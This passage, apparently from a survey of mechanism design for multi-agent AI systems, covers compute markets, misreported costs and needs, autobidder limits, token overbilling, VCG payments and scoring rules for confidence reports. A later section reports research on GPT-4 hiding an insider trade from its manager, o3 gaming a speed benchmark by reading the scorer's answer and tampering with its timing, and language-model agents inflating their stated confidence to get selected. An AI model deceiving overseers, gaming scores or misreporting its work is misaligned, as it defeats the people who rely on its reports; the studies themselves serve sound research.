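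In a test where agents bought information from several publishers, this market answered 73.4% of questions correctly. A single agent using the same small model managed 48.4%, and one using a much larger model reached 78.8% at about ten times the market's cost. The market's accuracy depended heavily on the learning method, and was only 40.0% with PPO, another common one. The market was also less decentralised than the bidding suggests, because it relied on a central language model to score how relevant each agent was to the current task. That model accounted for nearly half the cost.

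A market like this also needs competition. In a simpler test, some stages had only one possible buyer, which learned to bid almost nothing. The agents before it then couldn't cover their costs, and the chain collapsed. Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored trade. Better cost estimates would not have prevented the collapse, because the lone buyer was bidding in its own interest.

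### When the objective itself is wrong

A program can also respond correctly to prices while optimising the wrong objective. Suppose x units of compute are worth 12x − x²/2 to component 1 before running costs of 2 per unit. After those costs, they are worth 10x − x²/2, as in the original example. The component is supposed to subtract 2x, but its code always subtracts 12, the running cost of a planned 6 units. The total is right at 6 units, so a check at that amount doesn't reveal the error.

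The program now treats further units as costing nothing to run, so at price p it requests 12 − p units instead of 10 − p. The price that balances supply and demand rises from 4 to about 4.67, and total value falls from 76 to about 74.7. The coordinator can't distinguish the component from one that overstates its needs. Checking that its requests fall when the price rises wouldn't reveal the fault, because they still fall.

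The fault can show up during coordination if the program reports its costs separately. When the price changes, the amount requested changes too, and the running cost should change by 2 for each unit, but here it stays at 12. OptiLoop, the repair system from Xu and colleagues, combines evidence from short exchanges of proposals with a search of the code. It looks for marginal values that move the wrong way, plans close to zero when there is work to do, and costs that the code ignores or applies to fixed quantities. It then either patches a small coding mistake or rewrites the underlying description of the problem.

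OptiLoop works from a description of what the program should do, which the owner or someone the owner trusts has to provide. A coordinator that has access only to requests may be able to detect odd behaviour, but it often can't determine which objective the owner intended.

### What better models might change

Overspending seems the most likely of these problems to fade. The models that Liu and colleagues tested were small, and the one that reasoned before acting overspent much less often once it knew the prices. Better programming should also mean fewer wrongly coded objectives. The budget transfers that He and colleagues observed are harder to predict, because they depended so much on the model.

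Models may not get better at forecasting their own work simply by becoming more capable. In MarketBench, three models solved exactly the same share of tasks, but the average chance of success they stated ranged from 63.2% to 92.9%. Lin and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how well a model did a task and how well it estimated what the task would take. The MarketBench models have since been succeeded by newer ones, so the benchmark's exact figures may be out of date. Gemp and colleagues cite MarketBench as their reason for not relying on models' own estimates, but they didn't repeat the measurement.

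Bazaar gives a more direct reason not to assume that newer models do better. At their basic settings, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 10.0% of the profit possible with hindsight, compared with 29.5% for Opus 4.6 and 18.1% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.5 also did worse than GPT-5.3. More thinking closed much of the gap, and GPT-5.5 reached 30.7% at its highest setting, though from only three runs. With more thinking, GPT-5.4 missed far fewer profitable sales, but it gave up more money by charging too little on the sales it made. An operator therefore has to retest a component after changing its model or thinking setting, even if the new version is stronger in general.

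Some uncertainty about costs will remain however good the models become, because nobody can know before starting a repair how many hidden faults it will uncover. More accurate cost estimates may also make misreporting easier, since a component needs a fair idea of its true costs to identify which false report would benefit it.

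## False reports of cost, need and limits

Components that know their own needs can still gain by misstating them. A coordinator should expect them to ask for too much when compute is free and too little when they have to pay for it.

### Paying for compute, or getting it free

In the example, suppose the coordinator asks each component for its a, then works out the price at which their demands add up to 12 units. Components 2 and 3 truthfully report 8 and 6. If component 1 reports r, total demand is r + 14 − 3p, so the price is

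p = (r + 2)/3,

and component 1 receives x = r − p units. Together these give p = 1 + x/2. Each unit that component 1 goes without therefore lowers the price by 0.5, and it saves that amount on every unit it still buys.

If component 1 pays the price, its payoff is

10x − x²/2 − (1 + x/2)x = 9x − x²,

which is largest at x = 4.5. To get 4.5 units it has to report 7.75, and the price falls to 3.25. It gives up 1.5 units that were worth more to it than the original price of 4, but it pays less for the rest and comes out ahead.

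Suppose the coordinator divides the compute by the same calculation but charges nothing. Component 1's payoff is then 10x − x²/2, which rises until x = 10. Component 1 can get 10 units by reporting 16. Component 2 then receives the other two units and component 3 receives none.

| Rule | Report | Units for component 1 | Its payoff | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the price, true report | 10 | 6 | 18 | 76 |
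| Pays the price, best false report | 7.75 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 74.31 |
| Free use, true report | 10 | 6 | 42 | 76 |
| Free use, best false report | 16 | 10 | 50 | 64 |

The two false reports harm different parties. When component 1 understates its needs, all the components gain because they all pay the lower price, but the coordinator's income drops from 48 to 39. When component 1 exaggerates its needs, the other components lose their compute.

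The components are unlikely to stay truthful for long. If all three pay the price and each picks its best report given the others', they report about 7.33, 6 and 4.67. The price falls to 2, but total value is still 75.56 because the distortions partly cancel. The greater harm is that the price becomes misleading. An operator that sees a price of 2 would refuse to rent an extra unit of capacity for 3, even though that unit is still worth about 4 to the components.

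When use is free, each component responds to the others' exaggeration by exaggerating more. If the coordinator caps the reports, all three components report the maximum and receive four units each, for a total value of 72, which the coordinator could have achieved without asking for reports.

### The power to move a price

Component 1 gains by understating only because it is large enough to affect the price. A component that takes this effect into account is *price-anticipating*, as opposed to a price-taker. Suppose N components share 4N units, with values of 10, 8 and 6 in the same proportions as before. If the others report truthfully, the most that a component with an a of 10 can gain by understating is

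18/(N² − 1).

The gain from lying is 2.25 with three components and 0.02 with thirty, which is less than a hundredth as large. With thirty components, the effort of working out the best lie may outweigh the gain.

When compute is free, the gain from exaggerating need stays the same as the system grows. The same component gains 8 by taking 10 units instead of 6, whether it shares with two others or two thousand. A larger system therefore protects a coordinator that charges for compute, but not one that allocates it free according to reported need.

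Price-anticipating users can also do only limited damage, at least under one simple rule. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, studied users who share a communication link. Each user pays the sum it offers, and the manager divides the link in proportion to the offers, so a user who offers a third of the total receives a third of the link. The price per unit is the sum of the offers divided by the capacity, and the manager doesn't need to know what the link is worth to anyone. Several distributed systems have used this rule to allocate computing resources, according to *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015).

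If users take the price as given, the link's capacity is divided in the way that gives the greatest total value. If they anticipate their effect on the price, a user who holds a share s of the link behaves as if a further unit were worth (1 − s) times its true value. A user with 1% of the link therefore hardly lowers its offer, while a user with half the link acts as if more capacity were worth half its true value. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the users still get at least three quarters of the greatest possible total value.

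The worst case has one large user among countless small ones. Suppose each of 12 units is worth 1 to the large user and 0.5 to any small one. The best division gives all 12 to the large user, for a total value of 12. But the large user stops at six units, because it then acts as if the next were worth only 0.5, which is what the small users will pay. The small users take the other six, so the total is 6 + 3 = 9, three quarters of the best possible. In the compute example, where the components are more alike, the same rule would lose less than 1%.

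The proof assumes at least two users who have reached an equilibrium. Each user's value for capacity must be measured in money, rise smoothly with capacity and be concave. A component breaks these assumptions if it needs a large block of compute before it can start, or if it runs into a spending limit. The guarantee applies to this rule and doesn't automatically extend to a coordinator that asks for values of a.

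Johari and Tsitsiklis extend the bound to networks in which users make a separate offer for each link. The bound is weaker if the manager can add capacity at a cost. In that case, the largest possible loss is about 34% of the best total value after costs, according to Johari's *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*.

### Seven things to lie about

Components can report many things besides how much compute they want. Whether they lie by overstating or understating again depends on how the coordinator uses the report.

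| What is reported | Likely lie | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Too high | The buyer pays whatever cost is stated |
| Cost | Too low | The cheapest bid wins and the buyer covers overruns |
| Need | Too high | Use is free |
| Need | Too low | Lower demand cuts the price |
| Urgency | Too high | Urgent jobs go first at no extra charge |
| Progress | Too high | Payment or more funding depends on results |
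| Remaining capacity | Too low | Scarcity raises the seller's price |
| Remaining capacity | Too high | The seller wants more jobs than it can finish on time |
| Chance of success | Too high | The most confident component gets the job and failure costs it little |
| Own budget or target | Either way | Other programs change their behaviour in response |

Some false reports follow from the incentives alone. If marking a job as urgent is free, every component has a reason to do it, and the coordinator soon can't use the label to tell which jobs are urgent. If failure carries no penalty, a component that estimates its chance of success at 60% loses nothing by claiming 95%.

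A supplier can earn more by hiding capacity. Suppose it has 15 units to sell to the three components and keeps whatever they pay. If it reports all 15, the price is 3 and it earns 45. If it reports only 12, the price is 4 and it earns 48, but leaving three units idle reduces the total value of the compute from 86.5 to 76. Someone who saw only the price and the 12 units sold would not notice anything wrong.

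The evidence about false signals of need is better, because people have long shared large computer clusters. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011), a paper about dividing several resources among users, describes two cases. In one, a Yahoo cluster ran jobs in two stages, map and reduce, with separate slots for each. A user noticed that the map slots were crowded, so he ran his jobs as long reduce stages that also did the map work. In the other, a large search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy. Some users then put infinite loops in their code so that the machines always looked busy.

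These are anecdotes, but they describe what people did unprompted. Nobody had to state a false number in either case. The loops did use the processors, so a meter would have confirmed the high use that the company was rewarding. An overseer who checks reports against actual use can still be fooled if use itself is cheap to fake. Charging for machine time would have made the loops expensive.

### Advertisers who mislead their own bidding programs

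In online advertising, an advertiser may misreport its budget or target to its own autobidder, the program that bids on its behalf. This is a stranger case, because a tighter limit would seem only to restrict the advertiser's own program.

*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) shows how an advertiser can gain by giving its autobidder a false limit. The paper describes a game in two stages. Every advertiser first submits a limit to its autobidder, and the autobidders then bid against one another until they reach an equilibrium. A false limit that restricts the advertiser's own bids also changes how the other autobidders bid, and the advertiser may gain more from that change than it loses from the restriction.

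Their example has two advertisers and four advertising slots in second-price auctions. Advertiser 1 has a budget of 20 and advertiser 2 has a budget of 49. Each wants as much value as its budget allows and doesn't mind how much of the budget it spends. The slots are worth:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

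If advertiser 1 states its true budget, the programs can settle with advertiser 1 bidding 70% of its values and advertiser 2 bidding 91%. Advertiser 1 wins the first two slots, worth 42.1, and pays 19.11. It can't afford the third, which would bring its bill to 41.86.

If advertiser 1 instead reports a budget of 10, the programs can settle with advertiser 1 bidding its full values and advertiser 2 bidding only about 22% of its own. Advertiser 1 then wins the first three slots, worth 72.1, and pays 10 in total. Its higher bids also raise the price advertiser 2 must pay for slots that advertiser 1 loses. Slots 3 and 4 together would cost advertiser 2 exactly 50, one more than its budget, so it takes only slot 4 and leaves slot 3 to advertiser 1 at a low price.

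An auction passes Alimohammadi and colleagues' test if an advertiser can never gain by misstating its budget or target, whichever of the possible outcomes the bidding programs reach. Second-price auctions fail for both budgets and targets, as do first-price auctions in which programs may bid as they like. Any auction also fails if it treats bidders alike, allocates slots the same way when every bid is multiplied by the same amount, and makes truthful bids best for ordinary profit-seeking bidders. An advertiser can therefore gain by misstating its budget even in an auction where such bidders do best by bidding truthfully on each slot.

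First-price auctions give advertisers no incentive to lie if every program must use one multiplier for all its values, though an advertiser could get round this by splitting one campaign into several with different limits. Alimohammadi and colleagues also find that the incentive to lie is weak when two advertisers value the slots similarly, so that both compete hard for all of them.

The test is strict. In the example, the better outcome is also possible under the true budget. If advertiser 1 reports 20, the programs could settle on advertiser 1 bidding its full values and advertiser 2 bidding 30%, and advertiser 1 would win the same three slots. The lie helps advertiser 1 only if it moves the programs to a different possible outcome.

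In *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Liaw and Zhu (2025) object that the original test compares the worst outcome of telling the truth with the best outcome of lying. They propose two tests instead, one in which a risk-averse advertiser compares the worst outcome under each report and one in which an optimistic advertiser compares the best. Second-price auctions pass both tests for advertisers with a target cost per sale. If each bidding program must use one multiplier, as is usual, Liaw and Zhu prove this result only for two advertisers.

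Their favourable result for second-price auctions considers only advertisers that state a lower target than their true one. It doesn't cover budgets or advertisers that already know which outcome they are in. In *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Li and Tang (2022) start from the market's current state and follow how the programs would adjust after one advertiser changes its target. They find cases in second-price auctions where an advertiser gets more value by demanding a higher return. An advertiser that can experiment with its settings is closer to this situation than to choosing between two unknown worst cases. Li and Tang also find that first-price auctions with one multiplier per bidder largely avoid the problem.

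A bidder can sometimes profit by stating a looser target than its real one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding*, give an example in which the advertiser with the highest stated target wins each slot and pays the second-highest. An advertiser is willing to pay 4 per sale on average. Its strongest rival for the first slot states 5, and its only rival for the second states 1. If it truthfully reports 4, it wins only the second slot and pays 1. If it reports anything above 5, it wins both slots, paying 5 and 1, and its average cost of 3 is still below its real target.

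In that example, the rule treats each slot separately, although the advertiser cares about the average. A better program would have let the cheap slot offset the expensive one. The false target partly corrects for crude software, and improving the software would remove the reason for this particular false report.

All of this work consists of proofs, worked examples and simulations. It shows that advertisers can gain by submitting false limits, but not whether they do so. The gains depend on knowing a good deal about rivals. A small shop with a monthly budget probably doesn't know which false figure would help it, but a large agency that runs many campaigns and can compare their results might find out by trial and error.

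### Bills for tokens nobody else can count

The problem of false costs arises in ordinary purchases of language model output. The customer usually pays a fixed price per token, and the provider reports how many tokens the model produced, but only the provider observes the model generating them.

Even a customer who can see all the text can't be sure how many tokens the model generated, because the same text can be built from different tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "Damascus". A model might produce it as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider claims four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer then pays twice as much for the same word and can't show that the bill is wrong.

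Competition may make false reporting worse. A dishonest provider could advertise half its rival's price per token and report twice as many tokens as it used. It would earn the same as its rival on each answer but look much cheaper, and so attract more customers.

One possible safeguard is to make the provider publish the probability the model gave to each token, so that customers can challenge an implausible split. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard in general, but a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding it. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some tokens further and reports the new version only if it passes the plausibility check. With a small Llama model set to produce varied text, the program could inflate the token count by up to 11.2% under a loose check, 1.8% under a stricter one and 0.28% under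 the strictest they tried. The extra income generally exceeded the cost of running the check.

Charging by the character removes a provider's reason to misstate how it split an answer into tokens, because the customer can count the characters. The provider could still make the answer longer.

Customers have more trouble detecting an inflated bill when a model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), reasoning tokens are not visible to customers but "are billed as output tokens". *CoIn* (2025) reports that these hidden tokens often outnumber those in the answer by more than ten to one. If a provider used 2,000 hidden tokens to produce a 200-token answer and overstated the hidden part by a tenth, the charge for output would rise by about 9% and the answer would look the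 same.

A provider could overstate the number of hidden reasoning tokens, or it could pad the reasoning with cheap filler and count the tokens accurately. Services that run agents can also inflate the number of calls an agent makes to tools and other models, which the customer may not see either. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes this as "call inflation".

None of this proves that any provider has cheated. The nearest thing to evidence of what providers actually do is *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether providers make their models give longer answers than they otherwise would. In tests on open models, five kinds of hidden change each made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by an average of only about two percentage points. The researchers then audited 15 commercial services and flagged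 seven whose behaviour was consistent with padding.

Seven out of 15 is a lot, and the audit wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of normal cases in tests. But it can't reveal a provider's motive, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens the billed output as padding, even if the provider made it to improve its answers. They also assume that the providers reported their token counts accurately, so the finding doesn't cover false counts. For false bills, they cite an earlier audit of commercial gateways, which resell access to models. That audit found charges off by as much as 62.8%, though some of the error could be poor bookkeeping.

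Padding resembles the infinite loops on the search company's machines. In both cases the reported usage is accurate, but the system used more than it needed because somebody gained from it. A coordinator that pays AI components by the token gives them the same incentive, however carefully it verifies the count.

### Whether language-model agents lie without being told to

The examples so far involve misconduct by people and companies. There is less evidence about language-model agents, and much of it concerns what they did rather than what they needed. The bad token forecasts in MarketBench aren't evidence of misconduct, because nothing in that test rewarded a low forecast.

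*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio under pressure to perform. The model received an inside tip and traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported to its manager, it usually concealed the real reason for the trade. The researchers had not told it to deceive, but they had designed the situation to encourage deception, and GPT-4 is now an old model. It was also hiding a forbidden action, which is different from inflating a request for compute.

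Agents told to achieve a high score have produced false evidence of progress. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to speed up a small program. The model's code found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and interfered with the measurement of its own running time. As a result, o3 was scored as if it had written a fast program. It had been told to make the program fast but hadn't been told to cheat, so the deception was neither entirely unprompted nor ordered.

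Trained bidding programs show the same tendency. The lone buyer in Gemp and colleagues' market learned to bid almost nothing, the same strategy component 1 used when it reported 7.75. But bidders in a first-price auction are expected to bid below true value, so it is hard to call the bid a lie.

The argument that language-model agents may overstate their need for compute, mark routine jobs as urgent or hide spare capacity rests mainly on incentives. A component could act on these incentives without representing the price rule or intending to mislead. Suppose component 1 pays the price and has been truthfully reporting 10. If it tries 9, its payoff rises from 18 to about 19.56. A program that keeps any change that raises its payoff would continue lowering its report to about 7.75.

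## Payments and scores that reward true reports

Component 1 gained by reporting 7.75 instead of 10 because the false report lowered the price of every unit it bought. A coordinator can remove this gain by charging each component for the loss its presence causes the others. An accurate report is then a component's best choice, whatever the others report. Economists call a rule with this property truthful, and the best-known example is the VCG mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates their results to 1961–1973.

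### Charging for the loss to others

Under VCG, the components report how much they value compute, and the coordinator finds the division with the greatest total reported value. It then repeats the calculation, leaving out each component in turn. Each component pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total reported value.

With true reports, the components receive 6, 4 and 2 units, and components 2 and 3 get a total value of 34. Without component 1, they would receive 7 and 5 units, worth 31.5 and 17.5, a total of 49. Component 1's presence therefore reduces their total value by 15, and it pays that amount.

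| Component | Value of its units | Others' value without it | Others' value with it | Payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 49 | 34 | 15 | 27 |
| 2 | 24 | 64 | 52 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 73 | 66 | 7 | 3 |

Component 1's payoff is its own value minus its payment, or

own value − (49 − others' value) = total value − 49.

Component 1's report does not affect the 49, because the coordinator calculates it from the other two reports. Component 1 can therefore raise its payoff only by raising total value, and an accurate report already lets the coordinator maximise total value. If component 1 reports 7.75, total value falls to 74.31 and its payoff falls to 25.31. If it reports 16, its best lie when compute was free, total value falls to 64 and its payoff to 15. An accurate report is still best for component 1 if component 2 lies, because component 1's payoff then depends on component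 2's reported value, which the coordinator also uses to divide the compute.

Component 1 pays an average of 2.50 per unit, component 2 pays 3 and component 3 pays 3.50, whereas all three would pay 4 under a single price. For each unit it takes, component 1 pays what that unit would have been worth to the others. This value rises from 1 to 4 as component 1 takes more units, so its last unit costs 4, as it would under the single price, but its earlier units cost less. With many small components, the payments under the two rules are nearly the same.

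VCG also works in some cases where a single price fails. For a single item, it is a second-price auction, so if two jobs worth 10 and 9 compete for room that only one can use, the first runs and pays 9. VCG can also handle the earlier case in which component 1's use slows component 2 down, causing harm worth 1 per unit. If component 2 includes this harm in its report, component 1 receives the ideal 5⅓ units and pays about 17.78, of which 5.33 is for the slowdown. Xie and colleagues designed both a unit-price scheme and a VCG scheme for problems with such side effects. In their numerical tests, neither scheme was better for the participants in every task.

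### What the guarantee costs

The coordinator has to solve one extra optimisation for each component, so a hundred components require 101 calculations. It also has to find the best division each time. If it uses a quick approximation, a component may gain from a false report that steers the calculation towards a better result.

The payments may not balance. In the example the coordinator collects 34 and can't simply refund it, because a refund that depends on a component's own report would change that component's incentives. In other settings the coordinator must pay out more than it collects. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that no rule for trade can always be efficient, truthful, voluntary and balanced, as Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026) recount in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*.

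VCG also requires more private information than setting a price does, because the coordinator needs each component's whole schedule of values rather than only total demand. A company might not want to give that schedule to a coordinator run by a competitor. The components also have to trust the coordinator to calculate the payments correctly. If the coordinator keeps the payments, it could claim that components 2 and 3 would have had 55, rather than 49, without component 1, and component 1 couldn't check this without seeing their reports.

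Each component must also be able to pay its bill. If component 1 could spend only 12, it couldn't pay its bill of 15, and the argument for reporting accurately would no longer apply. The guarantee covers only one component acting alone, since two can sometimes gain by lying together.

### When components run the calculation

In a decentralised system, the components may do the calculation themselves by exchanging messages until they agree on a division. A component can then influence the result at many points, so an accurate first report is not enough. It must also do its share of the computation correctly and pass on the right messages, which economists call faithful execution.

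If component 1 helps to calculate how much the others would have had without it, and can lower that figure from 49 to 45, its bill falls from 15 to 11. The division of compute stays the same, so the problem can't be detected from the allocation. Zhong and Angeli (2025) report in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* that Parkes and Shneidman addressed this kind of problem in 2004 and proposed principles for distributing the computation in VCG.

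A component can also harm a rival by using different values in different parts of the calculation. Suppose component 2 uses its true value, a = 8, in the main calculation but a = 9 in the calculation without component 1. Component 1's payment rises from 15 to 22.25, while component 2's payoff doesn't change. Ordinary VCG prevents this by using the same report from each component throughout.

Zhong and Angeli designed a distributed version of VCG for agents that may be spiteful as well as selfish. The agents run one optimisation with everyone included and one with each agent left out in turn. No agent sends its complete cost function to the central unit. Each agent submits the outcomes it reached, and the central unit takes the median of the submissions for each run, collects the agents' stated costs for those outcomes, and sets the payments. It also filters the data on how quickly each agent's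 stated costs change.

They prove that this leads to efficient outcomes and truthful behaviour in the limit. They assume that costs are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. They also assume that an agent can cheat only by adopting a false cost function, possibly a different one for each run, and must then follow the algorithm.

False cost functions deserve attention because an agent that uses one but otherwise follows the algorithm looks just like an honest agent with different costs. Zhong and Angeli cite earlier work showing that a single malicious agent can drive some distributed algorithms to any result it chooses. A language-model agent that writes its own messages could also depart from the algorithm at any step, so an operator relying on this guarantee would have to put the algorithm in separate software that the agent can't alter.

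### A supplier, a retailer and a planning program

Bergemann and colleagues add VCG payments to the consensus planning protocol. In this protocol, a coordinator sends prices and a proposed plan to software agents, and each agent replies with the plan it would prefer. The coordinator adjusts the prices and the proposal until the agents agree. Bergemann and colleagues say the protocol has already worked for planning inside a retailer, which is an exception to Weitzman's finding that companies almost never ran themselves on internal prices.

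An outside supplier is harder to include than an internal department, because it can lie about its costs or refuse to take part. In an invented example, a retailer usually orders 40 units for one warehouse and 60 for another, which costs the retailer $220 and the supplier $610. Ordering 10 and 90 instead raises the retailer's costs to $250 but lowers the supplier's to $460, so the total falls from $830 to $710.

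Under VCG, the supplier pays the $30 that the change costs the retailer and keeps the remaining $120 of the saving. By the same rule, the retailer should receive the $150 that its cooperation saves the supplier, so the mechanism runs a $120 deficit. But the retailer runs the mechanism, so it would be paying itself and ends up no better off than before.

Bergemann and colleagues therefore add a fixed fee. With a $50 fee, the retailer gains $50 and the supplier gains $70. The supplier should accept any fee below $120, but the retailer doesn't know this limit because it depends on the supplier's private costs. If the fee is too high, the supplier keeps the old arrangement and the saving is lost. Bergemann and colleagues suggest trying different fees over time, though a supplier that noticed this might reject good offers to get a lower fee later.

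A price list can produce the same result. With the $50 fee, the retailer could offer to move 10, 20, 30 or 40 units to the second warehouse for $60, $70, $80 or $90. The supplier's total costs would then be $620, $580, $540 or $560, compared with $610 under the usual order. It would choose to move 30 units, which is also the best plan for both together. The supplier only has to choose from prices that its own statements can't change, without revealing its costs or understanding VCG.

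The supplier's software can also answer the coordinator's questions without revealing how it works, which Bergemann and colleagues consider a privacy advantage. However, a coordinator that asks enough questions could still learn a lot about the supplier's costs.

The payment also depends on what would have happened without the agreement. In the version for repeated weekly orders, Bergemann and colleagues assume that the supplier would have delivered everything the retailer ordered. They say that finding a baseline that resists manipulation without this assumption is an open problem. The retailer can collect its fee by overstating how much it values its usual way of ordering. Adding a constant amount to that value doesn't affect the choice among new plans, but adding a percentage can distort it. The mechanism therefore gives only the supplier a reason to be truthful. The paper reports no trial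 with real suppliers.

### Why an accuracy score fails near a cutoff

The payments described so far depend on how much a component says it values a resource. Often, a coordinator instead asks components how likely their work is to be useful, then selects the most confident components. This complicates matters because a component can gain from being selected even if its work turns out to be poor.

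A natural remedy is to score each agent's confidence once the result is known. The Brier score in the version used here is

S = 1 − (r − y)²,

where r is the reported probability that the work is useful, and y is 1 if it proves useful and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent believes the probability is q but reports q + d, its expected score falls by exactly d². The score is *strictly proper*, meaning that the true belief is the only report that gives the highest expected score.

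That stops being enough when a higher report also gets the agent selected. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the condition for profitable inflation. If selection brings a benefit b and the score has weight η, an agent that needs to add d to its report to be selected gains from doing so when

b > ηd².

Suppose the benefit is 0.2 and η is 1. An agent 0.1 below the cutoff gains 0.2 by inflating its report and loses only about 0.01. Deterring it would take an η of 20, and deterring an agent 0.01 below the cutoff would take an η of 2,000. No finite η is large enough for every case, because an agent gets the full benefit by crossing the cutoff, while the penalty for a tiny lie is close to zero.

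### How audited pivot scoring works

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, called the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, combines a VCG charge with an accuracy score. An agent receives the transfer

T = −G − P + (z/ε)(xy + ηS),

which is negative if the agent has to pay. Each term has a separate job.

- G is whatever the agent gains from the platform for being selected, such as exposure or credit towards future work. Subtracting it cancels the direct reward for getting above the cutoff.
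- P is the VCG charge, also known as the pivot charge. It equals the reported value that the other agents lose because this agent took a place.
- The term xy credits the agent with the actual value of its work, where x is the value of the place it received. An agent that isn't selected has an x of zero.
- ηS is the accuracy score. Without it, an agent could report any number that led to the same selection and be no worse off.
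- z is 1 if the platform audits the agent's work and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is the probability of an audit. Dividing by ε keeps the expected payment the same when audits are rare. At an audit rate of 30%, the platform multiplies each audited credit by about 3.3.

The platform must choose whom to audit without regard to the reports, and it must sometimes audit agents it didn't select. Otherwise, an agent could use its report to influence its chance of being audited.

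In an example with one place worth 1, agent A believes its work has a 60% chance of being useful, and agent B reports 70%. If A reports 80%, it wins the place. It pays 0.70 for displacing B but expects only 0.60 in credit, a loss of 0.10. With η at 1, the false report also lowers its expected accuracy score by 0.04, so its total expected loss is 0.14. If the platform used only the accuracy score and selection brought a benefit of 0.2, the same false report would gain A 0.16.

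A simpler alternative, compensated proper scoring, cancels the benefit of selection and applies the accuracy score without the VCG charge or the credit for useful work. It follows a 2011 proposal by Craig Boutilier and also rewards truthful reports in theory, though in the example A would lose only 0.04 by lying. The main advantage of the fuller rule is therefore that it penalises a lie more heavily when the lie changes the selection.

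### What the language models reported

Zhou and colleagues tested the incentives on 200 web searches. Six agents (four small Qwen models and two DeepSeek V4 Pro agents) each offered evidence, and the coordinator had room for two. The researchers recorded each agent's answer and initial stated confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoff rules.

When agents earned a reward for being selected but not for being accurate, their average confidence rose by 0.218 compared with simply asking them again. Of the agents that had started below the cutoff, 95.8% moved above it. Adding the accuracy score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that had started below the cutoff still moved above it.

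This is more direct evidence than the token forecasts in MarketBench, because here only the incentive changed and the reports rose with it. But the first answers were not a perfectly steady measure of belief. When the researchers asked again with the same payoff, the answers differed from the originals by 0.185 on average.

The second experiment added a tool that listed the expected payoff of every report an agent could submit. The tool didn't mark the best report, and each agent chose which one to submit.

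| Payoff rule | Expected payoffs listed? | Agents crossing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Selection pays | No | 95.8% |
| Selection pays, plus accuracy score | No | 51.6% |
| Selection pays, plus accuracy score | Yes | 75.3% |
| Compensated scoring | Yes | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.8% |

Both compensated rules worked very well, but the agents needed only to find the largest number in a list. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either rule on agents without the list, so the results don't show whether a language model could work out for itself that accurate reports are the most profitable. The list appears to have made inflation worse when inflation was profitable, since the crossing rate under the accuracy score was 75.3% with the list and 51.6% without it. An operator that helps agents understand their incentives therefore needs to be sure that those incentives reward accurate reports.

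Simple compensation reproduced the exact ranking implied by the agents' beliefs in 92.5% of searches, compared with 85.5% for audited pivot scoring, the fuller rule. Audited pivot scoring did better in simulations where a program chose each report using slightly wrong estimates of the payoffs. At one level of error, it cut the share of mistakes that changed the selection from 18.6% to 11.2%. Most of this advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for its larger payments.

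Other simulations show how much false confidence can harm a system. Six specialist agents competed for two places in tests on 50 database faults, and a program chose the most profitable reports. The share of faults diagnosed successfully rose from 62.7% under the accuracy score to 90.7% under audited pivot scoring. No language model chose the reports, so these results only check the rule's logic.

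If agents are poor at telling good work from bad, reporting their beliefs truthfully can't make up for it. In one test, the agents first revised their confidence together, which made the figures more accurate overall but less useful for choosing between agents. Their average squared error fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the selected search results also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

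The method's weakest assumption is probably that the platform knows exactly how much an agent benefits from being selected. If the agent gains even slightly more than the platform subtracts, it can again benefit from lying in cases close enough to the cutoff. In simulations where the platform's estimate of this benefit was off by 5%, audited pivot scoring produced the intended ranking only 46.5% of the time, and compensated scoring about 15%. If being selected also brings an agent customers or influence elsewhere, the platform may not be able to measure that benefit at all.

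Rare audits also make payments more variable. At an audit rate of 10%, the variance of payments was about 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web searches and 30 times as high in the database test. The platform audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. Average incentives stay the same, but the proof assumes that agents care only about average payments and think only about the current round, and it takes the quality of their work as given. A lower audit rate saves money, but the right rate depends on how much variation the agents can tolerate.

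### Preferences that change with the prompt

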